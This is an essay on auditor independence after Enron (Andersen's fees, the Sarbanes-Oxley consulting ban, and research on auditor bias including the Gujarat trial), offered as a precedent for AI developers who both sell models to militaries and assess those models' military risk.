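# Auditor independence rules after Enron as a precedent for judging the military risk of AI models

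## Enron, Arthur Andersen and the question for AI developers

Auditor independence rules are laws and professional standards meant to ensure that the firms that check company accounts have no stake in what they find. The United States tightened its rules sharply in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy trader Enron went bankrupt and its auditor, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, collapsed. In 2000 Andersen earned nearly as much from Enron for other work as for the audit, and over the years it had also charged Enron for advice on deals whose accounting it then approved. A few companies that train advanced AI models are now in a somewhat similar position, because they sell models to armed forces and also judge how dangerous those models are.

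### What an auditor does

A public company's managers prepare its accounts, which set out what the company owns, owes and earns. Managers care how those figures look, partly because their pay often depends on the share price. US law therefore makes the company hire and pay an outside accounting firm to examine the accounts and give a published opinion on whether they fairly present the company's finances. This examination is called a financial audit. Investors, lenders and pension funds rely on the opinion because they cannot go through the books themselves.

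Auditors rely on sampling and a good deal of judgment. C. E. Andrews, Andersen's global head of auditing, described the work to senators in December 2001 (*Senate Hearing 107-724*). Auditors test a selection of transactions to get reasonable, not absolute, assurance that the accounts contain no material error, meaning one large enough to matter to an investor. Enron's online trading system alone handled more than 500,000 transactions in 2000. When auditors find mistakes, they propose adjustments. Managers can decline to make them, and the auditors must then decide whether the accounts are still good enough to sign.

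In 1997, Enron's managers declined to make $51 million of adjustments, and Andersen still signed off on the accounts. The company reported net income of $105 million that year. Andrews explained that large one-off charges had depressed the year's profit, so the audit team compared the adjustments with "normalized" income instead and found that they came to less than 8 percent of it. That may have been a defensible reading of the standards, but it also shows how much discretion they gave an auditor who wanted to avoid a dispute with a client.

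### How Enron kept debt off its books

Enron ran much of its financing through special-purpose entities, which are legally separate companies or partnerships that a business sets up for a narrow purpose, such as paying for one investment. Such entities are not unusual in themselves. Robert Herdman, then chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of public companies, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that banks rely on them heavily. The sponsoring company's accounts depend on whether it must "consolidate" the entity, that is, add the entity's assets and debts to its own.

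The fullest early account of Enron's deals with these entities is *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), the findings of a committee that Enron's board set up to investigate them. It explains that, under the accounting rules of the time, a company could leave an entity off its balance sheet if an independent owner controlled the entity, put in equity worth at least 3 percent of its assets, and kept that money at risk. An entity with $100 million of assets could therefore borrow $97 million, take $3 million from an outsider, and add nothing to the sponsor's reported debt. Joseph Berardino, Andersen's chief executive, conceded to the U.S. House of Representatives that Enron could keep 97 percent of the risks and rewards of such a deal. He added that Andersen had long favored a rule based on who bore the risk but had lost that argument within the profession.

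Enron failed to meet even this low standard. In 1997 it wanted to replace its partner in JEDI, an investment fund that Enron did not consolidate. It helped one of its employees, Michael Kopper, form an entity named Chewco to buy the partner's half. Chewco needed outside equity but could not find a real investor. Andersen's auditors saw papers showing about $11.4 million from a large bank, enough to pass the 3 percent test. According to Andrews, they did not see a separate agreement that gave the bank cash collateral for half of that sum. With only half the money at risk, Chewco failed the test. JEDI also failed, because its treatment depended on Chewco's.

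Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, ran two partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that did business with Enron. The board knew about the conflict of interest and approved the arrangement, relying on internal reviews to keep the terms fair. Some of the deals took assets off Enron's books near the end of a reporting period. Enron sold seven assets to the partnerships in late 1999 and later bought back five of them, some within months.

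The "hedges" did more harm. In an ordinary hedge, a company pays an outsider to bear the loss if an investment falls in value. Enron instead made these contracts with entities that it had funded mainly with Enron stock, while LJM2 supplied the small amount of outside equity. The best known of these entities were the Raptors. If Enron's investments fell, the Raptors owed it money that they could pay only out of Enron shares, so Enron was insuring itself. For a while the contracts raised Enron's reported earnings, and the Raptors accounted for more than 80 percent of the pre-tax earnings it reported for the second half of 2000. Then the investments and Enron's share price fell together, and the Raptors could not pay.

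On October 16, 2001, Enron announced a $544 million charge against earnings and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity, both tied to LJM2. On November 8 it announced a restatement, which is a company's correction of accounts it has already published. This one covered Chewco and LJM1 and went back to 1997. Powers and colleagues gave its size for each full year, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Net income first reported | Reduction in net income | Reduction in equity | Increase in debt |
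|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 105 | 28 | 258 | 711 |
| 1998 | 703 | 133 | 391 | 561 |
| 1999 | 893 | 248 | 710 | 685 |
| 2000 | 979 | 99 | 754 | 628 |

The correction removed about 19 percent of the profit Enron had reported over the four years. Enron filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001. A year earlier, investors had valued the company at about $80 billion.

### What Andersen approved and what Enron paid it

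Powers and colleagues found that in nearly all of these deals, Andersen was extensively involved in working out the accounting and advised on the structure. Enron's records showed $5.7 million in fees for advice on Chewco and the LJM partnerships, on top of the ordinary audit fee. Andersen then audited accounting treatments it had helped to devise. The committee concluded that the firm had failed both to give the objective judgment that should have stopped the Raptors and to bring its concerns about Enron's controls to the board.

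Andersen disputed much of this. It said that Enron had withheld the crucial document about Chewco, and it admitted a mistake on LJM1 but called it an honest one. CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) quotes Andrews dismissing the committee's whole report as "nothing more than a self-review". This was partly fair, because one of the three committee members, Herbert Winokur, had chaired the board's finance committee while the deals were going through, and the investigators saw only some of Andersen's working papers. But Winokur took no part in the passages that judged the board, and the other two members criticized the directors harshly as well. Andersen's own reversals also support part of the criticism, since in the autumn of 2001 it told Enron to undo both the LJM1 treatment and the way Enron had recorded stock it issued to the Raptors.

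Some of Andersen's partners had been uneasy well before then. In February 2001 they discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. CNN Money (2002) reported that they decided to keep it, and that an internal e-mail listed the $100 million in fees Andersen might earn as a primary consideration. Another e-mail that month suggested worries about how Enron was disclosing its dealings with Fastow's partnerships. A week later the partner in charge of the audit told Enron's audit committee that Andersen had reviewed those disclosures and would give a clean opinion.

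For 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $52 million: $25 million for the audit and $27 million for everything else. The second figure became the best-known number in the affair, and people often took it to mean consulting. Andrews gave the U.S. Senate a breakdown:

- $13.3 million went on several consulting projects, none worth more than $3 million and none involving the installation of computer systems.
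- $4 million went to Andersen Consulting (now Accenture), a sister firm that had since separated from Andersen but whose fees Enron still had to report under Andersen's name.
- $3.5 million was for tax work.
- $3.2 million paid for a review of the controls in a new accounting system, which another large accounting firm had installed.
- $2.4 million was for work on securities filings and for "comfort letters", the assurances that auditors give to the banks selling a company's securities.

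On these figures, Andersen's own consulting came to about half of the $27 million. This is only a limited defense of Andersen, because its most compromising work, the advice on Chewco and the LJM deals, brought in just $5.7 million over about five years, far less than a single year's audit fee. A limit on large consulting bills might not have covered that work. Andrews also pointed out that clients pay their auditors whatever the work is, so the $25 million audit fee was itself a reason to keep Enron happy. He did not believe that the fees had compromised Andersen's independence. The Enron case alone cannot settle whether they did, since Andersen's errors could have come from the fees, poor judgment, missing documents or some mixture of these.

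The law at the time did little to keep the roles apart. From 1994 to 1998, Enron hired Andersen to do part of its internal auditing, the checks a company runs on itself. At the December 2001 House hearing, Representative Max Sandlin asked whether a firm that helped set up a special-purpose entity should also audit it. Herdman replied that he did not think there would be any prohibition.

### The shredding case and the end of Andersen

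The criminal case against Andersen concerned the destruction of documents. In October 2001, as Enron's troubles became public and the SEC began asking questions, Andersen told its employees to follow the firm's document retention policy, and they destroyed large quantities of Enron papers. The SEC served a subpoena on November 8. Mondaq's *Arthur Andersen's Victory Too Little Too Late* recounts that an e-mail with the words "No more shredding" circulated the next day. Enron dismissed Andersen in January 2002. Federal prosecutors indicted the firm for obstruction of justice in March, and a Houston jury convicted it on June 15.

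The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction on May 31, 2005. The offense required Andersen to have "corruptly" persuaded its staff to withhold or destroy documents, and the trial judge had not made clear to the jury that Andersen had to know its conduct was wrong. *Supreme Court Overturns Arthur Andersen's Conviction for Destroying Enron-Related Documents* (2005) quotes the justices as writing that it was "striking how little culpability the instructions required". The ruling came far too late to save the firm. Greenhouse reported in *Justices Reject Auditor Verdict in Enron Scandal* that clients had left after the indictment, Andersen had given up its licenses to practice in August 2002, and its US workforce of 28,000 had shrunk to a skeleton crew.

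The case against Andersen was about shredding documents, so neither the conviction nor its reversal settled whether the firm had audited Enron properly. The jury did not have to decide whether the Raptors' accounting was sound, or whether fees had swayed anyone. It is therefore a mistake to cite the conviction as proof that conflicts of interest corrupted the audit, or the reversal as proof that Andersen did nothing wrong, as people sometimes do.

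### WorldCom and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress held many hearings on Enron in the first half of 2002, and in April the House passed a fairly mild bill on auditing. A stricter Senate bill was moving slowly. Then, on June 25, the telephone company WorldCom disclosed that it had booked about $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as long-term investments, which turned losses into profits. This was cruder than anything at Enron, and Andersen had also been WorldCom's auditor. The Senate passed its bill 97 to 0 on July 15. President George W. Bush signed the final version, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, on July 30, five weeks after WorldCom's announcement.

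Three parts of the Act deal most directly with the relationship between auditor and client. It bars audit firms from selling most consulting and several other services to the companies they audit. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to register, inspect and discipline the auditors of public companies, which the profession had largely done itself. And it requires the partners who lead an audit to be replaced after a set number of years, though the firm may stay.

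### The question for AI developers

An AI developer here means a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. These companies carry out capability assessments, in which they test what a model can do and judge from the results how dangerous it is. They also publish safety frameworks, which are policies that list the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and the steps it will take if it finds them. Such tests could cover military uplift, which is how much a model increases a user's ability to plan, build or use military force.

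An army that buys an AI model is paying for military uplift. A developer with defense contracts therefore earns money from its model's usefulness in war, and it also decides how serious a risk that usefulness poses. Do the rules that Congress wrote for auditors after Enron give good reason to separate selling a model to the military from judging its military risk?

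## What independence means and how incentives bend judgment

Accountants have traditionally described independence as a matter of character. Cook (1950), an SEC commissioner at the time, told accountants that it "represents a state of mind". He reminded them of a hearing at which a senator asked a leading accountant, General Carter, "Who audits you?" Carter replied, "Our conscience." Regulators can't inspect a conscience, so they rely mostly on things they can check, such as shareholdings, debts and who did which work.

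### Independence in fact and in appearance

Rule 2-01 of Regulation S-X, the SEC's rulebook for company accounts, sets the legal definition of independence for auditors of US public companies. The SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants* states the aim that auditors be independent of their clients "both in fact and in appearance". An auditor lacks independence in fact if it cannot judge every issue in the audit objectively and impartially. It lacks independence in appearance if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that it cannot.

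Under the appearance test, the SEC doesn't have to prove what an auditor was thinking. It also can't rely on rumor, because the imaginary investor knows all the relevant facts. The SEC has said that appearances also matter for a practical reason, which is that investors who doubt an auditor's independence get little confidence from its opinion and are far less likely to buy the company's securities.

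In applying the definition, the SEC looks first at four questions:

- Does the relationship or service give the auditor and the client a shared interest, or conflicting ones? Owning the client's shares is the plainest case.
- Does it put the auditor in the position of auditing its own work? This is the problem of self-review.
- Does it make the auditor act as a manager or employee of the client?
- Does it make the auditor an advocate for the client?

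Andersen's work on the Raptors shows why self-review is a problem even if no extra money changes hands. U.S. Senate investigators found that Andersen helped Enron devise a series of repairs to keep the Raptors looking creditworthy. The repairs came in October 2000, December 2000 and March 2001. If Andersen had then rejected the accounting, it would have been rejecting its own advice. It did not change its opinion until September 2001.

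The SEC treats the four questions as general guidance and considers all the relevant circumstances. It also sets much more specific prohibitions. The audit firm, anyone closely involved in the audit, and those people's immediate families may not directly own even one share of the client. Someone who inherits shares has 30 days to get rid of them. An auditor may keep a car loan from a bank it audits if the bank lent on its normal terms and the car secures the debt, but any consumer loan balance there must be $10,000 or less. These limits are crude, since ten inherited shares are unlikely to corrupt anyone, but they are easy to check and avoid arguments about motives. The Center for Audit Quality (2021), which speaks for the US auditing profession, noted that the SEC's latest amendments changed some of the specific restrictions but left the general standard alone.

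### Honesty, competence and accuracy

An auditor can be independent and still lack other qualities that a good auditor needs, so a failed audit does not prove that the auditor had lost its independence.

Independence is different from honesty, competence and accuracy. An auditor who forgets that she owns ten shares in a client is not independent under the SEC's rule, even if she is honest and competent and the accounts she signs are right in every detail. A second auditor, who has no ties to the client but skips the tests and signs a statement that he did them, is independent but dishonest. A third has no ties and does every test in good faith, but she lacks competence because she does not understand the client's energy contracts.

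An audit's accuracy depends partly on luck and on what the client reveals. If Enron withheld the crucial document about Chewco, as Andersen said, an auditor with no stake in Enron might well have approved the same accounting.

The SEC later alleged that David Duncan, the Andersen partner in charge of the Enron audit, was reckless in not knowing that the audit reports he signed were false, according to Accounting Today's *Enron Auditor Agrees to SEC Injunction*. He could have been reckless in this way without lying or thinking about fees. He accepted a permanent suspension from practicing before the SEC, without admitting or denying the allegations. Researchers who study auditor independence have the same difficulty identifying motives, because they can count the accounts that turned out wrong but cannot see why the auditor approved them.

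### How much does one client matter?

The simplest measure of an auditor's dependence on a client is the client's share of the auditor's total fees. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million for 2000, and Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9.3 billion:

$52 million ÷ $9,300 million ≈ 0.0056, or about 0.6 percent

Enron's fees made up about 0.6 percent of Andersen's revenue, or roughly two days' worth. By this measure, Andersen depended little on Enron and had strong reason to protect its reputation with its other clients.

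Enron's $52 million in fees was trivial for Andersen as a whole but very important to the few partners who decided whether to approve the Raptors. Most of those partners worked in Houston, where Enron had its headquarters. For an office with revenue of $350 million, a $52 million client would be about 15 percent of the total. For a partner who spends most of his time on one client, that client would account for nearly all of his fees. Enron's fees were important to the Houston office, and Duncan's pay and standing in the firm depended heavily on keeping the account.

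The international ethics code for accountants sets numerical limits on how much an audit firm can depend on one client for fees. The code, written by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), is stricter for auditors of "public interest entities", which include listed companies. Under IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021), if such a client provides more than 15 percent of a firm's total fees for two years in a row, the firm must consider whether a review by an outside accountant before it signs the opinion would be an adequate safeguard, and if so arrange one. If the dependence lasts five years, the firm must give up the audit unless there is a compelling public-interest reason to stay, such as a lack of other firms able to do the job, and a regulator or professional body agrees. IESBA explained that it saw no safeguard that could make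 such dependence acceptable indefinitely. For other clients, the threshold is 30 percent for five years, and exceeding it leads to an outside review but does not force the firm to give up the audit.

None of this would have caught Andersen, because 15 percent of $9.3 billion is about $1.4 billion, some 27 times what Enron paid. The threshold guards against a small firm depending on one big client, and it is hard to imagine any company reaching it at one of the giant accounting firms. IESBA recognizes that a single office or partner can also depend too much on a client, but it sets no percentage for this. Its suggested remedies include review by someone outside the audit team and ensuring that the client's fees do not significantly influence the partner's pay. The second remedy comes closer to addressing what seems to have gone wrong in Houston.

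### Bias without corruption

A dependent auditor might knowingly sign accounts that are wrong, or he might persuade himself that they are fine. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein, Don Moore and Philip Tetlock, who have written about auditors since the 1990s, think self-persuasion is the usual case. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this process "moral seduction" and argues that professionals are often unaware of how compromised they have become.

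Roughly, the argument is that self-interest acts on people quickly and without effort, while professional duty takes deliberate thought. An auditor who has spent months with a client's managers recalls their arguments more easily than the replies. Once he has told them that an accounting treatment is acceptable, believing it is more comfortable than thinking himself a hypocrite. The managers also usually propose a figure first, so he only has to decide whether he can accept it. If this is right, telling auditors to be objective will not help much, because they think they already are.

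Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested parts of this argument in three experiments. The first used 139 auditors who had recently moved from Andersen to one of the Big Four, the four largest accounting firms. They read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. In one, a sporting-goods chain had sold 12,000 lifetime memberships at $70 each and counted all the money as income in the first year. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company accepted its accounting 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those working for the investor.

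The difference is modest, and the cases were hypothetical. There was also no neutral group, so part of the gap may come from auditors becoming stricter on behalf of a wary investor. But the manipulation was very weak. Nobody paid these auditors more for saying yes or asked them to defend their answers to a client. They also had strong reason to be on guard, because they had just seen their old firm destroyed and had signed a consent form with the words "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

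The second experiment used 112 paid volunteers in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. They all read the same description of a company that was for sale. The agents first advised their own side in public, then each gave the experimenters a private valuation. The experimenters told them to be as impartial as possible and offered a $3 bonus for coming within $3 million of the value chosen by a panel of eight accounting and finance professors, which was $14 million. On average, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

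The agents knew their role might have affected their valuations, but they badly misjudged how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by an average of $130,000, but those valuations averaged $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

Moore and his coauthors also varied the pay. Some agents received a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some could receive up to $10 in "future business" at their client's discretion. These differences had no significant effect on the agents' private bias, although the researchers had expected more bias from agents with more at stake. Agents on the flat fee leaned toward their client even though they gained nothing by it.

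In the third experiment, with 112 more volunteers, every agent received the same flat fee, and the experimenters varied how well agents knew their clients. Some agents never met their clients, some sat beside them and exchanged only paperwork, and some chatted with them for a few minutes about hobbies and home towns. The gap between the two sides appeared again ($16.5 million against $11.3 million), but closeness did not significantly affect it. Of the agents, 57 percent bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, but only 25 percent were.

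The experiments could easily have missed a real effect of pay, because each had just 56 agents spread over six conditions and only a few dollars were at stake. They do support the claim that simply being on someone's side can bias a private judgment, even when people are paid to be accurate. Moore and colleagues conclude that eliminating partisan allegiances may be the only way to eliminate the conflict. If so, a rule that removes one source of income but leaves the same people serving the same client will only partly solve the problem.

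### Do reputation and lawsuits keep auditors straight?

Some economists and accounting scholars reply that real auditors face risks that these volunteers did not, and that these risks offset the temptation of the fee. An auditor who approves false accounts can be sued, lose his license and, in extreme cases, go to prison. His firm's business depends almost entirely on its credibility, and judging by the 0.6 percent figure, it should not risk that credibility for any single client.

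Moore and colleagues concede that none of their participants faced punishment for fraud, and they call this perhaps the most serious limit on applying the results elsewhere. But they doubt that fear of punishment cancels out the pressure to please a client. Upsetting a client has immediate consequences, while a lawsuit may come years later or never. Fear of punishment also works best on people who know they are doing something wrong, and under the theory of unconscious bias, biased auditors do not know it.

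Andersen's collapse can support either side, because it shows how much an audit firm has to lose and also that the prospect of this loss did not prevent the Enron audit from failing. In the reputation argument, the firm acts like one person who weighs all the gains and losses. In practice, the benefit of keeping a client goes mostly to one partner and one office, while tens of thousands of colleagues share the damage from a scandal.

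Similar evidence comes from credit rating agencies, which grade the riskiness of bonds and are usually paid by the companies that issue them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites Griffin and Tang's comparison of two teams inside a single agency. The internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and the gap predicted later downgrades. Both teams shared a brand and a legal department, so the agency's reputation was not enough to make the business-oriented team as accurate.

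### The Gujarat trial

The best direct evidence on what happens when auditors' incentives change comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to run a trial that randomly assigned some factories to a new audit system.

Under the old system, which dated from 1996, a factory with high pollution potential had to hire and pay a private firm to measure its emissions three times a year and report the results to the regulator. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories were paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit that should have cost about 40,000 to carry out, so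 some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

The trial covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. It ran through the audit years 2009 and 2010, with 233 plants in the new system and 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
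3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants in the old system and repeated the auditors' readings. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat readings showed that 59 percent did. Auditors had placed 73 percent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but only 19 percent were in that range. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

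The new system cut these false reports from 29 percent of readings to about 5 percent. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned them than at the plants that had hired them, so better auditors do not explain the improvement.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The drop was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings.

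The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The likely reason is that the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. More honest audit reports therefore led plants far over the limit to cut back, but gave plants slightly over it much less reason to do so.

The Gujarat trial does not show which of the four parts made the difference, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The researchers did not have enough plants to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, paying auditors from a central pool would not stop plants from shopping for a lenient one. Without checks, auditors might simply pocket the higher pay or pass it back to the plant as a kickback. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy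 began, which hints that the bonuses mattered, but this was a comparison over time rather than a randomized one. The trial therefore does not prove that changing who pays is enough, or that spot checks alone are enough.

There are other reasons to apply the result with care. Much of the false reporting in Gujarat looks like fabrication, so the trial is better evidence about deliberate cheating than about the unconscious bias in the valuation experiments. Pollution is also easy to measure again. A second team can test the same chimney ten days later, whereas a second accountant reviewing a doubtful valuation may just have a different opinion. *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary from J-PAL, the research center that hosts the study, says it is reasonable to assume that adapted versions would have similar results elsewhere. Duflo and colleagues are more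 cautious. They warn that the findings may not carry over to other sectors, that two years is a short time, and that the people doing the repeat readings might eventually collude with the auditors. They also suggest that financial auditors, who need time to learn a client's books, might need assignments of more than a year.

### The client still pays

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave the job of hiring, paying and overseeing a company's auditor to the audit committee, which is made up of independent directors on the company's board. This took the decision away from the managers whose figures the auditor examines. Unlike in the Gujarat system, though, the auditor's fee still comes from the company, which can replace an auditor it finds difficult. Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform, Sarbanes-Oxley included, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

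IESBA, one of the profession's own rule-makers, accepts that a fee negotiated and paid by the client creates a self-interest threat to the auditor's independence and may also expose the auditor to intimidation. It bans audit fees that depend on the result but permits the basic arrangement, which it says users of accounts generally recognize and accept.

Changing the payer would not necessarily remove the conflict. CPA Australia, a professional body for accountants, told IESBA that a threat can arise whoever pays, even a regulator. This is a fair point, since an auditor who depends on a regulator's fees may learn to find what the regulator hopes to find. In Gujarat the central pool was combined with random assignment and repeat readings, so neither the plants nor the auditors could count on a convenient result. Congress let clients keep paying for their audits but restricted what else an auditor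 could sell to the same client.

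## The ban on selling consulting to audit clients

Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 107–204*, 2002) makes it unlawful for a public company's auditor to provide certain listed services to that company "contemporaneously with the audit". The ban applies to each client separately, so a firm that audits one airline cannot design that airline's accounting software but can design a rival airline's. Congress left accounting firms free to run consulting businesses of any size, as long as they sold the listed services only to companies they did not audit.

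### The nine categories

The Act bans eight named kinds of service and a ninth category, which covers any others the PCAOB prohibits. The bans mostly follow from the SEC's four guiding questions about whether an auditor would share interests with the client, audit its own work, act as the client's management or advocate for the client.

| Service | Example | Why it threatens independence |
|---|---|---|
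| Bookkeeping and other work on the accounts | Keeping the ledger or drafting the financial statements | The auditor would be checking its own entries |
| Design of financial information systems | Building the software that produces the figures | The auditor would have to test a system it built |
| Appraisals, valuations and fairness opinions | Estimating what a subsidiary is worth | The auditor would have to challenge its own estimate |
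| Actuarial services | Calculating what a company owes its pensioners | The auditor's own calculation would appear in the accounts |
| Internal audit outsourcing | Running the company's checks on itself | The auditor would rely on its own checks and do part of management's job |
| Management functions and human resources | Filling in as finance director, or recruiting one | The auditor would be judging its own decisions, or a person it recommended |
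| Broker, investment adviser or investment banking services | Selling the client's shares to investors | The auditor would be promoting the company it is supposed to examine |
| Legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit | Defending the client in court | A lawyer must take the client's side, and an auditor must not |
| Anything else the PCAOB prohibits by regulation | A service that Congress did not foresee | Depends on the service |

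The SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence, Frequently Asked Questions* (2019) interprets these categories strictly. For the first five, the SEC's rules make an exception if it is reasonable to conclude that the auditor will not have to examine the results, but the SEC's staff presume that it will. An auditor cannot keep a subsidiary's books on the ground that the subsidiary is too small to matter, because deciding which subsidiaries matter is part of the audit. It also cannot translate a foreign client's filings into English, because choosing the words for accounting terms means making decisions for the client's managers.

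The ban can depend on small differences between software products. An auditor may sell a client a program that prepares its tax returns, if the audit committee approves, but may not sell an add-on that uses the same data to calculate the tax figures for the published accounts. The auditor would then have designed part of the system it audits.

The staff also warn that a firm about to stop auditing a company could lose its independence by bidding for consulting work that it could lawfully do once it has left. They worry that the audit team might give way to managers to improve the firm's chances.

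### What an auditor may still sell

Tax work is the most important service that Congress left off the list. Section 201 expressly allows it if the audit committee approves in advance. An auditor can prepare a client's tax return and advise it on how to pay less tax, even though the resulting tax bill appears in the accounts the auditor checks. In 2005 the PCAOB restricted auditors' part in aggressive tax schemes. It also adopted its own ban on contingent fees, such as a percentage of the tax saved, without the exception that the SEC's existing ban makes for some tax work. An auditor paid a contingent fee would put its own income at risk by questioning the client's tax saving.

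*Auditor Independence*, a 2024 article in the *Southern California Law Review*, lists other permitted work, including reviews of payroll software, audits of pension plans, audits that foreign governments require, and separate audits of a division the client plans to sell. Much of this work recurs every year, which makes it attractive to the firms.

The same article puts non-audit services at 18 percent of the fees that public companies paid their auditors in 2021. The share was 52 percent at Enron in 2000, when around half was common among large companies. Some of the fall reflects the ban, but some occurred because the Act also required auditors of larger companies to examine their clients' internal controls, which raised audit fees and so lowered the non-audit share.

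Section 201 would have banned only part of the work Andersen did for Enron. It would have barred the internal audit work Andersen did from 1994 to 1998. Andersen could probably have kept the $3.5 million of tax work and the $3.2 million review of an accounting system that another firm had installed. The comfort letters would also have been legal, since the Act treats them as auditing services. Whether the $13.3 million of consulting was legal would have depended on what each project involved.

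The advice on Chewco and the LJM partnerships is the hardest case and the most important. No category of banned service plainly covers it. Auditors still discuss with clients how to account for a deal before it happens, and forbidding this would be odd, since mistakes would then be found only afterwards. An auditor that helps design the deal goes beyond such discussion, and the SEC could treat that as a service related to the financial statements or as self-review under its general standard. A list of banned services works well for software projects, but it works rather badly for conversations because someone has to decide when discussion has become design.

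### Approval by the audit committee

Under Section 202, a company's audit committee must approve in advance both the audit and any permitted non-audit work the auditor does for the company. The committee can delegate this to one or more independent directors, who report their decisions to the full committee. The company must also disclose approvals of non-audit work to investors.

There is an exception for small amounts, with three conditions:

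- The unapproved services come to no more than 5 percent of what the company pays its auditor that year.
- The company did not realize at the time that they were non-audit services.
- Someone brings them promptly to the committee, which approves them before the audit is finished.

On Enron's $52 million bill for 2000, the limit would have been $2.6 million. The second condition restricts the exception to honest mistakes, so managers can't deliberately use it to buy services up to the limit.

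Section 301 puts the audit committee in charge of hiring and paying the auditor, and bars its members from accepting consulting or other fees from the company apart from their pay as directors. Stock exchanges must refuse to list companies that do not comply. The rule would have prohibited an arrangement at Enron, where John Wakeham, a member of the audit committee, was also earning $72,000 a year from the company as a consultant.

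Still, directors' approval is a safeguard only to the extent that they understand what they are approving. Enron's board approved Fastow's partnerships even though it knew he had a conflict of interest. It might well have approved a consulting contract with the auditor too.

Section 206 deals with auditors who go to work for their clients. If a company's chief executive, controller, chief financial officer or chief accounting officer worked on its audit for an accounting firm during the year before the current audit began, that firm may not do the audit and so loses the client. The SEC's version covers more jobs, including any in which a person can influence the financial statements or the people who prepare them, and extends to subsidiaries.

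An auditor who hopes for a job with a client has a reason to be agreeable. If he becomes the client's finance chief, his former colleagues on the audit may trust him too readily, and he knows what they plan to test. The required one-year wait is short, however. Richard Causey, Enron's chief accounting officer, had left Andersen in 1991, so the rule would not have applied to him by the time of the Raptors.

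### From the 2000 fight to the 2020 changes

The SEC had tried to restrict consulting before Enron failed. Its chairman, Arthur Levitt, proposed new limits in June 2000. Three of the five giant accounting firms, Andersen, Deloitte and KPMG, fought the proposal, while Ernst & Young (EY) and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) were willing to accept limits. EY had just sold its consulting arm and PwC was looking for a buyer, so they had less to lose. Kenneth Lay, Enron's chairman, wrote to Levitt that September to oppose the plan and praised his company's arrangement with Andersen.

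The SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, the rule adopted that November, was a compromise. The SEC had received nearly 3,000 comment letters and heard almost 100 witnesses over four days. Some commenters wanted a total ban on non-audit services for audit clients, and others wanted no rule. The SEC rejected a total ban because it thought some services were riskier than others. It banned or limited several kinds of work, but still let auditors install financial systems under certain conditions and do much of a client's internal auditing.

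The rule also made most public companies disclose how much they paid their auditors for other services. The $27 million figure for Enron came from these disclosures, which also gave researchers their first large dataset on the question in decades. Auditors had until August 5, 2002 to comply with the new limits on valuations and internal audit work. President Bush signed the much stricter Sarbanes-Oxley Act six days before that deadline.

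The SEC put the Act into effect in 2003 through *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*. One provision went beyond the statutory list by making an audit firm lose its independence if it pays an audit partner for selling that partner's client anything other than audit and closely related services. This comes closer to addressing the problem of Andersen's Houston partners, but a partner can still benefit when the firm as a whole does well.

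Audit firms continued to violate the rules. According to *Auditor Independence*, the SEC alleged in 2019 that PwC had broken them in 19 engagements for 15 public companies, and PwC paid $7.9 million. In 2014, KPMG paid $8.2 million to settle allegations that it provided bookkeeping and other banned services to affiliates of its audit clients. These sums are small for firms with revenues in the tens of billions, but a client may have to pay for a new audit if its auditor turns out not to be independent.

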